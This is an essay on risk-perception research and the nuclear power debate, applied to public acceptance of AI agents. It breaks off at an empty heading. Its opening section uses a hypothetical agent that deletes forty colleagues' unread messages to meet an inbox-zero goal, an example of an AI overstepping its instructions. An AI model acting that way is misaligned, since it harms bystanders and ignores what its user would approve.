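# Public dread, perceived control and the acceptance of autonomous AI agents

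## AI agents and the measurement of perceived risk

Risk perception is the field of psychology that studies how people judge danger and why they accept some hazards and resist others. It took shape in the 1970s, during the controversy over nuclear power, and researchers have since applied its methods to subjects including bird flu, genetically modified food and financial decisions. The same questions now apply to AI agents, which are artificial intelligence systems that take actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, with some independence from their users. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent, but the same model becomes one when a developer connects it to an email account or a payment service and allows it to act there.

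Scholars disagree about how well public fear or calm about a technology reflects its danger. Some think that fear commonly exceeds the danger. Others hold that ordinary people consider things that death tolls leave out, or that acceptance depends mainly on trust, benefits and values. There is also the opposite worry, that people who feel in control grow careless. Much of the evidence in these disputes comes from one method of measuring opinion, which grew out of a 1969 paper by an engineer and a questionnaire that psychologists published in 1978.

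### Users and bystanders

Suppose a manager asks an agent to get her inbox down to zero unread messages. The agent files the newsletters, as she wanted, and then deletes forty unread messages from colleagues because that also brings the count to zero. This is a small case of misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues goals or uses methods that its developers and users did not intend. Here the agent pursued the goal the manager gave it, but used a method she would never have approved.

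Only the manager chose to use the agent, and some of her colleagues may never learn that software deleted what they wrote. Acceptance can therefore mean willingness to use an agent or willingness to tolerate other people's use of one, and a person may well have either without the other.

The manager and her colleagues also differ in control. Perceived control is a person's belief that they can prevent, stop or undo a harm. Effective control is the degree to which their intervention does so. The manager may believe that she can recover the messages from the trash folder, but she is wrong if the agent has emptied it. Her colleagues cannot recover the messages and do not believe they can. Perceived risk and assessed risk differ in a similar way. Perceived risk is how risky people judge something to be, as surveys or experiments measure it. Assessed risk is an estimate of likelihood and severity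 that analysts make from incidents, tests or models, and it can also be wrong.

### Starr's inference from behaviour

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr tried to estimate how much risk people accept from their past behavior, a method known as revealed preferences. His premise was that a society reaches an acceptable balance of benefit and cost through trial, error and correction, so existing balances show what its members will tolerate. According to Otway and Cohen's *Revealed Preferences* (1975), the method assumes that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns of deaths, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions.

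Starr first looked at miners and found that their accident rates rose with roughly the cube of their wages, so a doubling of pay went with about eight times the risk. He then estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars for several everyday activities and plotted one against the other. He classed some of the activities as voluntary and others, such as the supply of electric power, as involuntary. The two groups fell along separate curves, and from the gap between them he drew the paper's best-known estimate, that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.

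The evidence for Starr's ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is much weaker than its fame suggests. Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's data and found that the involuntary curve rested on only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. Without it, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit, while voluntary risk rose with the 1.8 power. Curves that differ this much in steepness cross, so the ratio between them depends on the level of benefit at which it is measured, and is one to one where they cross.

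Changing the assumptions could also move individual points a long way. Starr put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 a person by estimating how much national income would be lost without it, while Otway and Cohen showed that using the output of the utility industries instead would give about $100. They rejected Starr's number but still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure play an important part in acceptance. They also noted that Starr had included caveats that later writers tended to drop.

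Starr's division of risks into voluntary and involuntary was also doubtful. In *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, the Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2002) pointed out that the scheme would count a trip in one's own sailing boat as voluntary and a trip on a car ferry as involuntary, although nobody forces the ferry's passengers aboard.

Accident records are also limited as evidence of why people accept a risk, because they count deaths, while people act on what they believe about the chance of death. Voluntary activities also tend to differ from involuntary ones in several ways at once. A skier chooses to ski, but she also steers, knows the slope, and would not kill many other people if she fell. Fatality counts cannot separate the effects of these differences. Figures on how many people have adopted AI agents would have the same defect and a worse one, since they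 would leave out people affected by an agent they had not adopted, such as the colleagues whose messages disappeared.

### The 1978 questionnaire

Doubts about Starr's assumptions led Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues to put the question to people directly in the 1978 study *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, describes the aim as an analysis parallel to Starr's, using preferences expressed in a questionnaire instead of revealed preferences. Researchers now call this approach the psychometric paradigm.

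The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands. They considered 30 activities and technologies, including swimming, bicycles, home appliances, surgery, smoking, handguns, pesticides and nuclear power. Some judged each item's risk of death, and others judged its benefit to society. Each participant ranked the items, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item that seemed twice as risky as the lowest received 20. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable and, if not, how many times safer the item would have to become.

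Participants then rated each item from 1 to 7 on nine traits that might explain why one risk feels worse than another. Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the whole exercise in 2013, with the same 30 items and nearly the same wording, and reported the results in *What makes risk acceptable?* (2016). The average scores they found for nuclear power and motor vehicles show how the scales work.

| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
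|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 |
| Immediacy | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 |
| Known to those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 2.14 |
| Known to science | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| Controllability | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.73 | 5.70 |
| Catastrophic potential | kills one at a time | kills many at once | 5.97 | 4.10 |
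| Dread | people think of it calmly | gut-level dread | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| Severity | certain not to be fatal | certain to be fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 |

Car crashes kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power scored 5.28 for dread and motor vehicles only 2.56. That gap is the widest in the table, followed by the gap in controllability, which was 2.19 for nuclear power and 4.41 for motor vehicles. Participants also saw nuclear power as much more likely to kill many people at once (5.97 against 4.10). They did not think that scientists knew little about it, and the two technologies' scores for scientific knowledge differed by only about a third of a point.

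For the 1978 control question, participants rated how far a person engaged in an activity could avoid death or serious injury through skill or diligence. A driver can brake, for example, while someone living beside a reactor has no comparable option. With an AI agent, the control that matters is often the ability to stop an action or reverse it afterwards, which the 1978 wording does not cover.

### From nine scales to two factors

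The researchers then averaged each activity's ratings on each scale across all participants, which produced a grid of 30 activities by nine scales. Many of the scales gave similar results. For example, activities rated as voluntary also tended to be rated as controllable and well known, so it seemed likely that fewer than nine numbers could describe each activity.

Factor analysis finds a smaller set of measures that summarizes the original ones. Suppose that thirty pupils have marks in nine subjects, that those who do well in algebra mostly do well in geometry and physics, and that those who do well in French mostly do well in German and history. A teacher could describe each pupil fairly well with one number for mathematics and another for languages. In the risk studies, the activities correspond to the pupils and the nine scales to the subjects.

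The calculation starts from correlations, which are numbers between −1 and 1 that show how closely two columns rise and fall together. In the 2013 data, dread and severity had a correlation of 0.75, so the activities that people dreaded were mostly the ones they thought deadly. The first factor is the weighted sum of the nine scales that captures as much as possible of the differences among the 30 activities. The second factor is a weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains. A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor, and a loading near 1 or −1 means that the scale and the factor are almost the same thing.

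The output is a table of loadings on unnamed factors, which researchers name by looking at what the heavily loading scales have in common. In 2013 the scales that loaded most heavily on the first factor were knowledge among those exposed (0.98), newness, knowledge to science and delay. Dread (0.90), lack of control (0.88, with the scale reversed) and catastrophic potential (0.85) loaded heavily on the second, with severity and involuntariness somewhat lower. The two factors together accounted for 84 per cent of the variation in the grid.

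Researchers call the first group of traits unknown risk and the second dread risk. As later studies defined them, unknown risk covers hazards that are new, unobservable, delayed in their effects and poorly understood, while dread risk covers gut fear, lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal outcomes and unfair exposure, where some people bear the danger and others get the benefit. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed. Slovic and colleagues considered dread risk the most important factor. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier laypeople judged the hazard to be and the more strictly they wanted the state to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed expected annual deaths more closely.

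### What held up in 2013

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited 83 people across the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and dropped eight who were clearly not reading the instructions. That left 75, of whom 33 had judged risks and 42 had judged benefits.

The results had changed little after 35 years. The 30 items fell in nearly the same order of perceived risk as in 1978, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and the order of perceived benefits matched even more closely, at 0.91. Perceived risk and perceived benefit were again unrelated across the 30 items. Two factors again explained most of the variation. The unknown factor's share fell from 59 per cent in 1978 to 47 per cent in 2013, while the dread factor's share rose from 21 to 37 per cent. Nuclear power, an outlier on both factors in 1978, remained high on dread but had fallen to tenth place on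 unknown risk.

The link between perceived risk and the wish for more safety did not replicate. In 1978, the riskier people thought an item was, the more they wanted it made safer, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too small to distinguish from zero. For example, the participants who judged risk gave nuclear power a score of 64 and motor vehicles 50, but they wanted cars to be nearly eight times safer and nuclear power only two and a half times. The sample of 33 people is too small to rely on the exact figures, but they are a reason not to treat dread as a demand for action. The 1978 finding that people accept more risk from activities they consider more beneficial also did not replicate.

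### Averages and individuals

The high percentages describe average ratings, which fit a theory better than individual ratings do. Suppose that each person's rating is partly an opinion that most people share and partly a personal quirk. Across 75 people the quirks largely cancel, so the 30 mean scores may lie close to a line even though any single person's ratings scatter widely around it. In the 2013 data the two factors accounted for 60 per cent of the differences in average perceived risk. To conclude that they account for 60 per cent of what one person thinks would be an example of the ecological fallacy. Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, put the share at only around 20 per cent in unaveraged data.

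Slovic and colleagues, who founded the method, had come across the problem themselves. They reanalysed the answers of 95 laypeople to see, for each hazard separately, whether people who gave it a higher score on a trait also thought it riskier. For six of the nine traits, including control, there was hardly any relation. Only one of the 180 correlations for these traits exceeded 0.30, for the voluntariness of exposure to pesticides. Dread was more closely related to perceived risk, with a correlation of at least 0.20 for 13 of the 30 hazards, and severity reached that level for 22. They called this modest support for the theory at the level of individuals. They also explained that the correlations had to be low, because if nearly everyone dreads nuclear power, dread cannot explain why some people think it riskier than others do.

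That excuse has some merit. *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm* (Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues, 2007) used a survey in Santiago, Chile, to separate the effect of using raw answers instead of averages from the effect of comparing people instead of hazards, which earlier critics had conflated. Each change lowered the explanatory power of the factors by about the same amount. *Exploring the Psychometric Paradigm*, a survey of 131 residents of Norwich, England, also found that some of the strong correlations between traits disappeared at the level of individuals. However, *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) reports that the classic factors explain individual participants better than researchers had supposed.

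The traits therefore explain differences between technologies much better than differences between people. They help explain why the public as a whole might place AI agents nearer to nuclear power or nearer to cars, but they are poor predictors of which individuals will let an agent handle their bank accounts.

### Cause, and the person at risk

A correlation between dread and perceived risk fits two explanations equally well. People may judge nuclear power risky because they dread it, or they may dread it because they have concluded that it is risky. Sjöberg thinks the second is more likely and criticizes researchers in the psychometric tradition for never addressing the question. His later paper, *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), also argues that novelty carries little weight in risk perception and that researchers had not measured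 dread properly.

In the 2013 data, when Fox-Glassman and Weber held the other eight traits constant, each extra point of controllability went with 14.7 more points of perceived risk. Reading this association as causal would be a mistake, since it would imply that better brakes make a car seem more dangerous. Handguns and smoking, which participants rated as both fairly controllable and very risky, probably account for much of it, and nine closely related traits are hard to separate with only 30 items. To learn whether control changes perceived risk, a researcher has to vary the control that people have and measure how their judgements change, as later experimenters did.

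Ratings of risk also depend on whose risk the question is about. People generally rate a risk to others as larger than the same risk to themselves, and Sjöberg reports that the size of the difference is strongly related to perceived control. The difference is very large for smoking, which people believe they have a good deal of control over, and small for nuclear power. When a questionnaire does not specify whose risk to rate, respondents seem to answer for people in general.

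In the spring of 1999, Sjöberg and a colleague surveyed a representative sample of Swedes about information technology. Nearly two thirds of those approached completed the 25-page questionnaire. As with smoking, respondents saw the dangers, such as viruses and credit card fraud, as mainly a problem for other people. Sjöberg took this to mean that they believed, rightly or wrongly, that they could protect themselves. He had not expected this result, because in most earlier studies of technologies, ratings of personal and general risk were similar.

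AI agents could produce either pattern. The manager with the empty inbox might answer as a smoker would, confident that she can look after herself, while her colleagues might answer like people who live near a power station. A survey question about "the risk of AI agents" would mix the two kinds of answer if it didn't specify who was at risk.

### Control as a separate dimension

Lack of control is usually part of the definition of dread risk, but analyses have not always grouped the two together. In the original 1978 analysis, controllability loaded mainly on the other factor, unknown risk (−0.83), and only weakly on dread risk (−0.24). By 2013 it loaded mainly on dread risk (−0.88) and less on unknown risk (−0.34). Involuntariness shifted less, from loading almost wholly on unknown risk in 1978 to loading about equally on the two factors in 2013 (0.64 and 0.65). Fox-Glassman and Weber caution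 that both samples were too small for a strict comparison. They add that studies by the original team in the 1980s had already placed both traits with dread.

*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a University at Buffalo study in the *Journal of Risk Research*, used the same nine traits to examine American opinion on four hazards: COVID-19, mpox, and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, gut dread and fatal consequences formed a dread factor for all four. Being unknown to the public and being unknown to scientists formed an unknown factor. But lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor for two of the four hazards.

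Two hazards out of four is limited evidence, and diseases and vaccines are quite different from software. The analysis also looks for patterns in how people differ over a single hazard, whereas the 1978 and 2013 studies compared 30 hazards with one another. However, researchers studying AI agents are also dealing with a single technology about which people differ.

It is safer to measure dread and perceived control separately, even though the textbook definition of "dread risk" combines them. A user may feel able to stop her own agent and still dread what large numbers of agents might do in other people's hands, and a bystander may have no control over an agent and feel no dread of it. A questionnaire that adds control and dread into one score would miss both cases, and could record a drop in "dread risk" when only the feeling of control had changed. For example, a stop button may increase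 users' sense of control without reducing their dread. Designers can make such changes quickly, but the potential for catastrophe depends on what agents can do and where people use them.

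## The view that fear exceeds danger, and the case of nuclear power

People dread nuclear power much more than cars, although cars kill far more people. Some American writers on law and politics regard such gaps between fear and danger as mistakes. They argue that vivid and uncontrollable hazards draw fear and public money away from duller ones, such as air pollution, where the same money would save more lives. They conclude that safety rules should be based on assessed risk. Nuclear power is their best-known example, and writers on AI policy have begun to use it too.

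### Wildavsky, Breyer and Sunstein

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that a new technology usually brings some dangers and removes others. If a government blocks the technology until its makers prove it safe, the public goes without the protection it would have provided. A ban on a new drug, for instance, spares patients the side effects but leaves them with the disease. Wildavsky thought that societies learn to manage danger largely through small failures, which cannot happen if nobody may try anything new. He wanted governments to rely less on predicting every harm and more on resilience, the capacity to recover from harm and learn from it.

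In *Breaking the Vicious Circle* (1993), Stephen Breyer, a federal judge who later joined the Supreme Court, drew on a case from his own court about a toxic waste dump in New Hampshire. One company was disputing the cost of the last stage of the clean-up. The site was already clean enough for children to eat small amounts of the soil on 70 days a year without significant harm. Spending another $9.3 million would have raised that to 245 days, but no children played there, because the site was a swamp.

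The circle in Breyer's title begins with public alarm, which leads Congress to pass strict and detailed laws. Agencies then fill gaps in the science with cautious assumptions, and the resulting rules make the hazard look worse, which alarms the public again. Breyer proposed a small corps of career officials with experience in Congress and several agencies. They would compare hazards, move resources to where they would save more lives, and have some protection from political pressure.

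The legal scholar Cass Sunstein reached a similar conclusion from psychology. In *The Laws of Fear* (2001), an essay on Paul Slovic's research, he argued that ordinary people make many mistakes about risk and that sensible law will follow statistical evidence instead. His later book *Laws of Fear* (2005) criticized the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. He argued that the principle, taken strictly, forbids every option. It would rule out a reactor because of accidents, and the coal plant that would run in its place because of its smoke. Sunstein preferred to weigh costs against benefits, an approach that Dan Kahan and colleagues criticized for treating differences in values as errors.

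Sunstein also thinks that emotion distorts attention in both directions, so a danger that nobody can picture may get too little. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he described underreaction as a serious problem and suggested using vivid reminders of past disasters to make people protect themselves. As an exception, he thought extra precaution could be reasonable against possible catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate.

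### Probability neglect

Sunstein calls the main error probability neglect, the tendency to disregard how unlikely a harm is when the risk arouses strong emotion (*Probability Neglect*, 2002). Sunstein recounts that after 11 September 2001 many Americans stopped flying and bought gas masks. Those who drove long distances instead probably increased their danger, since driving kills more people per mile than flying.

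An experiment that Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee published in 2001 shows the effect. They asked some participants how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and others how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. For the loss of money, the typical answer was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent, which is close to the probability multiplied by the loss. For the shock, the typical answer rose only from $7 to $10, although the shock was 99 times as likely.

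These were hypothetical payments for a brief pain, whereas opinions about nuclear power form over years. Someone who opposes a reactor may also know the odds and object to something else. However, there is evidence that people overestimated the death toll of a nuclear disaster. For *Rating the Risks*, the psychologists behind the 1978 questionnaire asked people how many deaths each technology caused in an average year, and how many times higher the toll would be in a disastrous one. Multiplying the two answers gives the deaths a person expected in a disastrous year. For nuclear power, more than a quarter of respondents expected at least 100,000.

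The official Reactor Safety Study of 1975 had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year with 100 reactors running. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the public's error, because prompt deaths exclude cancers that appear years later, and respondents may have counted those. In January 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, after a review found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its odds.

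### Deaths per unit of electricity

Half a century of operation now provides a better measure. In *What Are the Safest and Cleanest Sources of Energy?* (2020, since updated), Hannah Ritchie divided the deaths attributed to each source by the terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity it had produced. One TWh is roughly what 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year.

| Source | Deaths per TWh |
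|---|---|
| Coal | 24.6 |
| Oil | 18.4 |
| Natural gas | 2.8 |
| Hydropower | 1.3 |
| Wind | 0.04 |
| Nuclear | 0.03 |
| Solar | 0.02 |

The fossil fuel figures come from a 2007 study of European power plants by Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson, and consist mostly of deaths from air pollution. Doctors cannot identify these deaths individually, so researchers estimate how much pollution people breathe and apply the increase in death rates that health studies associate with that amount. Most of the hydropower deaths come from the 1975 failure of the Banqiao dam in China. For nuclear power, Ritchie counted 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima. Nearly all the Fukushima deaths resulted from the stress and disruption of the evacuation.

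The Chernobyl figure is much disputed. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the roughly 600,000 people who received the highest doses. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) estimated about 16,000 cancer deaths across Europe by 2065, with a plausible range of 6,700 to 38,000. A report for Green members of the European Parliament put the worldwide total at 30,000 to 60,000. The estimates differ mainly in how many people they include and whether they assume that very small doses cause harm in proportion to their size. If small doses do, a tiny extra risk spread over hundreds of millions of people adds up to thousands of deaths.

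There is good reason to use one of the higher estimates here, because the coal figure already includes modelled deaths among large numbers of people who each breathed a little pollution, and a fair comparison should treat small doses of radiation the same way. The world's reactors had produced about 97,000 TWh by the time of Ritchie's calculation. Replacing her Chernobyl figure with 16,000 deaths raises the nuclear rate to about 0.19 deaths per TWh, and 60,000 deaths would raise it to about 0.64. Even the higher rate is less than a quarter of the rate for gas and about one fortieth of the rate for coal. However, whether nuclear power ranks above or below wind and solar depends on which estimate is used.

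### What Germany's retreat cost

The effect of closing reactors on deaths depends on what replaces them, so a low death rate from nuclear power does not by itself establish that closing reactors increases deaths. Germany is a useful case because it closed working reactors suddenly and for reasons unrelated to their running costs. Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had recently extended the reactors' lives. After the Fukushima accident of 11 March 2011, an estimated 250,000 people joined protests across the country. Within days of the accident, the government took eight of the seventeen reactors offline, and it soon decided to close all of them by 2022.

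Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, tried to estimate what would have happened without the phase-out. Simply comparing the years before and after 2011 would have been misleading, because coal prices fell and wind and solar capacity grew over the same period. Total coal generation stayed roughly constant, so they had to estimate how far it would have fallen if the reactors had kept running.

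The three economists trained a machine learning model to predict a power plant's output from electricity demand, the weather, fuel costs, the availability of other plants and the plant's own characteristics. They used about 4.5 million hourly records of individual plants' output from 2015 to 2017. On data it had not seen, the model explained 61 per cent of the variation in hourly output and 93 per cent of the variation in annual averages. They then ran it for 2010 to 2017 under two scenarios. In the first, the reactors closed as they did in reality. In the second, those reactors kept running at 80 per cent of capacity on average, which left less demand for coal plants, gas plants and imports to meet. The economists estimated the effect of the closures as the difference between the two scenarios.

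*The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020), a Toulouse School of Economics summary of these results for general readers, reports that the closures raised output from fossil fuel plants by 15 per cent and imports by 37 per cent. The estimated cost was about $12 billion a year, made up of $1.6 billion in higher production costs, $1.8 billion for carbon dioxide, and $8.7 billion for 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution, valued at $7.9 million each. The estimated savings from fewer accidents and less waste were under $200 million a year.

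In the published version of the study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost lower, at €3 to €8 billion a year, still mostly from air pollution. They concluded that policymakers would have to overestimate the risk or cost of an accident significantly to think the phase-out worthwhile. As a rough calculation, suppose that a major accident would cost €300 billion. If the phase-out costs €3 billion a year, closing ten reactors would pay for itself only if they had a 1 per cent chance of such an accident between them each year, or one in a thousand per reactor. The world has had two accidents on the scale of Chernobyl and Fukushima in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, which is about one in ten thousand. An accident would have to be ten times as likely as that, or cost ten times as much, to justify the closures.

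The model cannot produce the usual margins of error, and the main analysis assumes that the phase-out left other things unchanged, including investment in new plants. If the closures encouraged Germans to build wind farms sooner, the true cost is lower than estimated. The economists tested some of these assumptions separately, for example by removing from the model fossil fuel plants that Germany might not have needed if the reactors had stayed open.

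### What Japan's shutdown cost

In Japan, the harm came instead through electricity prices, which rose after utilities shut down all of the country's reactors following Fukushima and imported more fossil fuel. Prices rose more in some regions than in others because the regions had relied on nuclear power to different degrees. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi used these differences to estimate how much people cut their electricity use as prices rose, and whether deaths in cold weather then increased.

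They estimated that higher electricity prices caused at least 1,280 additional deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities. Those cities contain only 28 per cent of the population, so they concluded that the higher prices had killed more people nationally than the accident, even counting deaths from the evacuation. This estimate is less certain than the finding that cold homes are dangerous, because the Japanese government was also urging people to save electricity after the accident. Households that turned down the heating for that reason could be mistaken for households responding to the price.

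The German and Japanese studies support the central claim of Wildavsky and Sunstein that precautions against a frightening hazard can do more harm than the hazard. Few people would have noticed this harm, because a death from pollution or cold looks like any other death from heart or lung disease, while television channels repeatedly showed the explosions at Fukushima. In a 2015 survey, more than 81 per cent of Germans still supported the nuclear phase-out.

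### Did fear stop nuclear power?

In Germany, public opposition clearly closed reactors that would otherwise have kept running. But the Fukushima accident revived an earlier policy, a complete phase-out that a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens had negotiated around 2000 after decades of protest. Waste disposal was a large part of the dispute.

Opposition to nuclear power may also have involved more than fear. In a pilot study, Otway and Fishbein (1976), *The Determinants of Attitude Formation*, compared supporters and opponents. They predicted each person's overall attitude from how strongly the person believed that nuclear power had certain attributes and how good or bad the person thought each attribute was. The two groups differed significantly in their beliefs about the benefits of nuclear power but not in their beliefs about its risks. One small early study is not conclusive,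 but it gives a reason not to assume that opponents were simply more frightened.

The claim that fear stopped nuclear power is more doubtful in the United States, where construction costs were a large part of the problem. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined the costs of 107 American plants. Whenever the country's total nuclear capacity doubled, the cost of building a unit of capacity more than doubled. In three of the four standard designs, the first plant was the cheapest, although engineers usually expect later copies of a design to cost less.

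Supporters of the fear explanation can reply that frightened voters demanded the rules that raised these costs. Eash-Gates and colleagues offer some support for this. Between 1976 and 1987, 72 per cent of the cost increase came from indirect costs, such as engineering services and site supervision. According to a government database from the period, many of these resulted from new safety rules, constant redesign and rework. Workers also began installing steel and concrete much more slowly just after the accident at Three Mile Island.

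But the researchers also found causes that had little to do with safety. In a survey at six plants, construction workers were unproductive for 75 per cent of their scheduled hours, largely because of poor management, missing tools and materials, and crowded work areas. The researchers then studied in detail the containment building, a steel and concrete shell that prevents radioactive material from escaping. They attributed about 30 per cent of its cost increase between 1976 and 2017 to safety staff and inspections interfering with construction. Most of the rest came from design changes and from falling productivity for other reasons.

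That 30 per cent applies only to the direct costs of a building that made up just 3 or 4 per cent of total plant costs in 1976 and 1987, and safety rules probably also influenced some of the design changes. Some safety rules address real dangers, so the costs they add are not necessarily the result of exaggerated fear. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025), in *Fission for Algorithms*, argue against weakening nuclear regulation to supply AI companies with power. American utilities had also begun cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, as growth in electricity demand slowed. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that fear closed reactors in Germany and was one of several causes of the American decline.

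### Whether dread lasts

Public support for nuclear power has recovered in the United States, so dread did not make it permanently unacceptable there. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* (2025) found that 61 per cent of Americans favoured nuclear energy, up from 55 per cent in 2023 and one point short of the 2010 record. The American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025) cites another poll that found 72 per cent in favour, but the society represents the profession and acknowledges that the surveys sometimes differ widely.

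Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that a record 46 per cent of Americans wanted more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53 per cent opposed a plant in their own area and 45 per cent favoured one. Opponents outnumbered supporters by eight points, compared with 13 to 29 points in Gallup's polls between 2001 and 2007. Younger adults were almost evenly divided, while 59 per cent of those aged 55 and over were opposed.

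None of these questions measures dread. The 2013 repeat of the original questionnaire still found high dread of nuclear power, so people may have come to accept the technology for its benefits while still dreading it. People can also oppose a local building without fearing a catastrophe. Fortune (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans in the same Gallup survey opposed an AI data centre in their area, 18 points more than opposed a nuclear plant. People can object to a data centre because of noise or electricity bills without having any opinion about AI agents.

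### The nuclear lesson applied to AI

A common argument in AI policy is that excessive regulation killed nuclear power and would do the same to AI, but the evidence on construction costs makes this too simple. A 2025 article in Just Security, an online forum on law and policy, made a more careful version of the argument. It presented preventing an AI "Chernobyl moment" as a way to protect American leadership and democratic values. It also warned against letting speculative fears lead to heavy-handed regulation, and called for expertise and agility instead.

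Even someone who cares only about safety has reason to take the argument seriously, because AI agents may do work that prevents harm, such as finding errors in prescriptions or flaws in software. A ban would lose those benefits, just as Germany lost the low-carbon electricity from its nuclear plants, and the people harmed would again be hard to identify. One serious accident could also turn the public against agents in general, including uses where they had worked well. Developers who want agents to be widely used therefore have a reason to prevent accidents, and regulators have a reason to decide in advance how they will respond to one.

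Historians are wary of such comparisons. The Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* warns that simple historical analogies underestimate the complexity of global governance. A more specific difficulty for AI agents is that the case against nuclear fear depends on a long operating record. Ritchie could calculate deaths per unit of electricity because reactors had run for decades and researchers had studied their accidents in detail. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Expansion of the Nuclear Industry*, which opposes building reactors for AI firms, calls AI technologies "untested and unproven".

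A short record without a disaster gives little information about how often rare disasters happen. If a system completes *n* independent tasks without a catastrophe, the highest plausible probability of a catastrophe per task, at 95 per cent confidence, is about 3/*n*. Three million safe tasks would therefore still be compatible with a rate of one catastrophe per million tasks, which would mean an average of one a day for a company whose agents performed a million tasks daily.

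Even this calculation favors agents, because it assumes future tasks will resemble past ones. Developers replace models within months and give the new ones more tools and independence, so one model's record may not apply to the next. Copies of a model can also share a flaw and fail together, in which case a million tasks provide much less evidence than a million independent trials.

Agents may be better compared with nuclear power in 1975, when analysts had to estimate the risk of a reactor disaster from models and a short history. The public probably overestimated the risk then, but the experts were also more confident than their evidence allowed. Sunstein makes an exception for catastrophes of unknown probability, which would allow precautions against agents that he would reject for an established technology.

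## The view that public judgement counts what death tolls omit

Paul Slovic and Baruch Fischhoff, two of the psychologists behind the 1978 questionnaire, argued that public fear differs from death tolls partly because laypeople have a wider idea of risk than analysts do. They accepted that laypeople often get facts about hazards wrong, but said they also consider whether the people in danger agreed to it, whether those people share in the benefits, whether one accident could kill thousands, and whether the harm will reach later generations. Annual death counts measure none of these, so someone who knows that reactors have killed few people may object to them without making a mistake.

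### Where laypeople and experts disagreed

In *Perception of risk* (*Science*, 1987), Slovic compared how several groups of Americans had ranked 30 activities and technologies, with 1 as the riskiest. The groups included 40 members of the League of Women Voters, 25 members of a business and professional club called the Active Club, and 15 professional risk assessors.

| Item | League members | Active Club | Experts |
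|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Smoking | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Surgery | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 12 | 29 |
| Electric power (non-nuclear) | 18 | 19 | 9 |
| Swimming | 19 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 24 | 7 |

League members and experts both put cars and smoking near the top of their risk rankings. They disagreed most about nuclear power, which the League ranked 1st and the experts 20th, and X-rays, which the League ranked 22nd and the experts 7th.

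The League members ranked nuclear power first for risk, but they did not think it killed many people in a normal year. In *Rating the Risks*, their typical estimate was about 20 deaths, lower than for any other item. Laypeople's estimates of deaths were roughly in the right order across the hazards, although they were too low for common causes and too high for rare ones. Their ratings of risk depended less on deaths than on other things, such as the chance of a catastrophe. The experts seem to have treated risk and annual deaths as nearly the same thing, since the two had a correlation of 0.92.

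X-rays fit Slovic's case less well. League members estimated that X-rays caused about 90 deaths a year, while the technical estimate was 2,300. If they had known the higher figure, they might have ranked X-rays about where the experts did, so at least part of the disagreement was about facts. The disagreement has lasted, however. *The perception gap* (Slovic, 2012) reported that surveys in the United States and elsewhere consistently found more concern about nuclear power and its waste than about X-rays or radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. Most radiation experts saw less risk in nuclear power than the public did, and more in X-rays and radon.

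The 15 experts are also a doubtful benchmark. They included a geographer, a lawyer and an economist, and nobody could have specialized in all 30 hazards. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine such comparisons in 2001 and found little evidence that experts judge risks more accurately than laypeople.

### Choosing what to count

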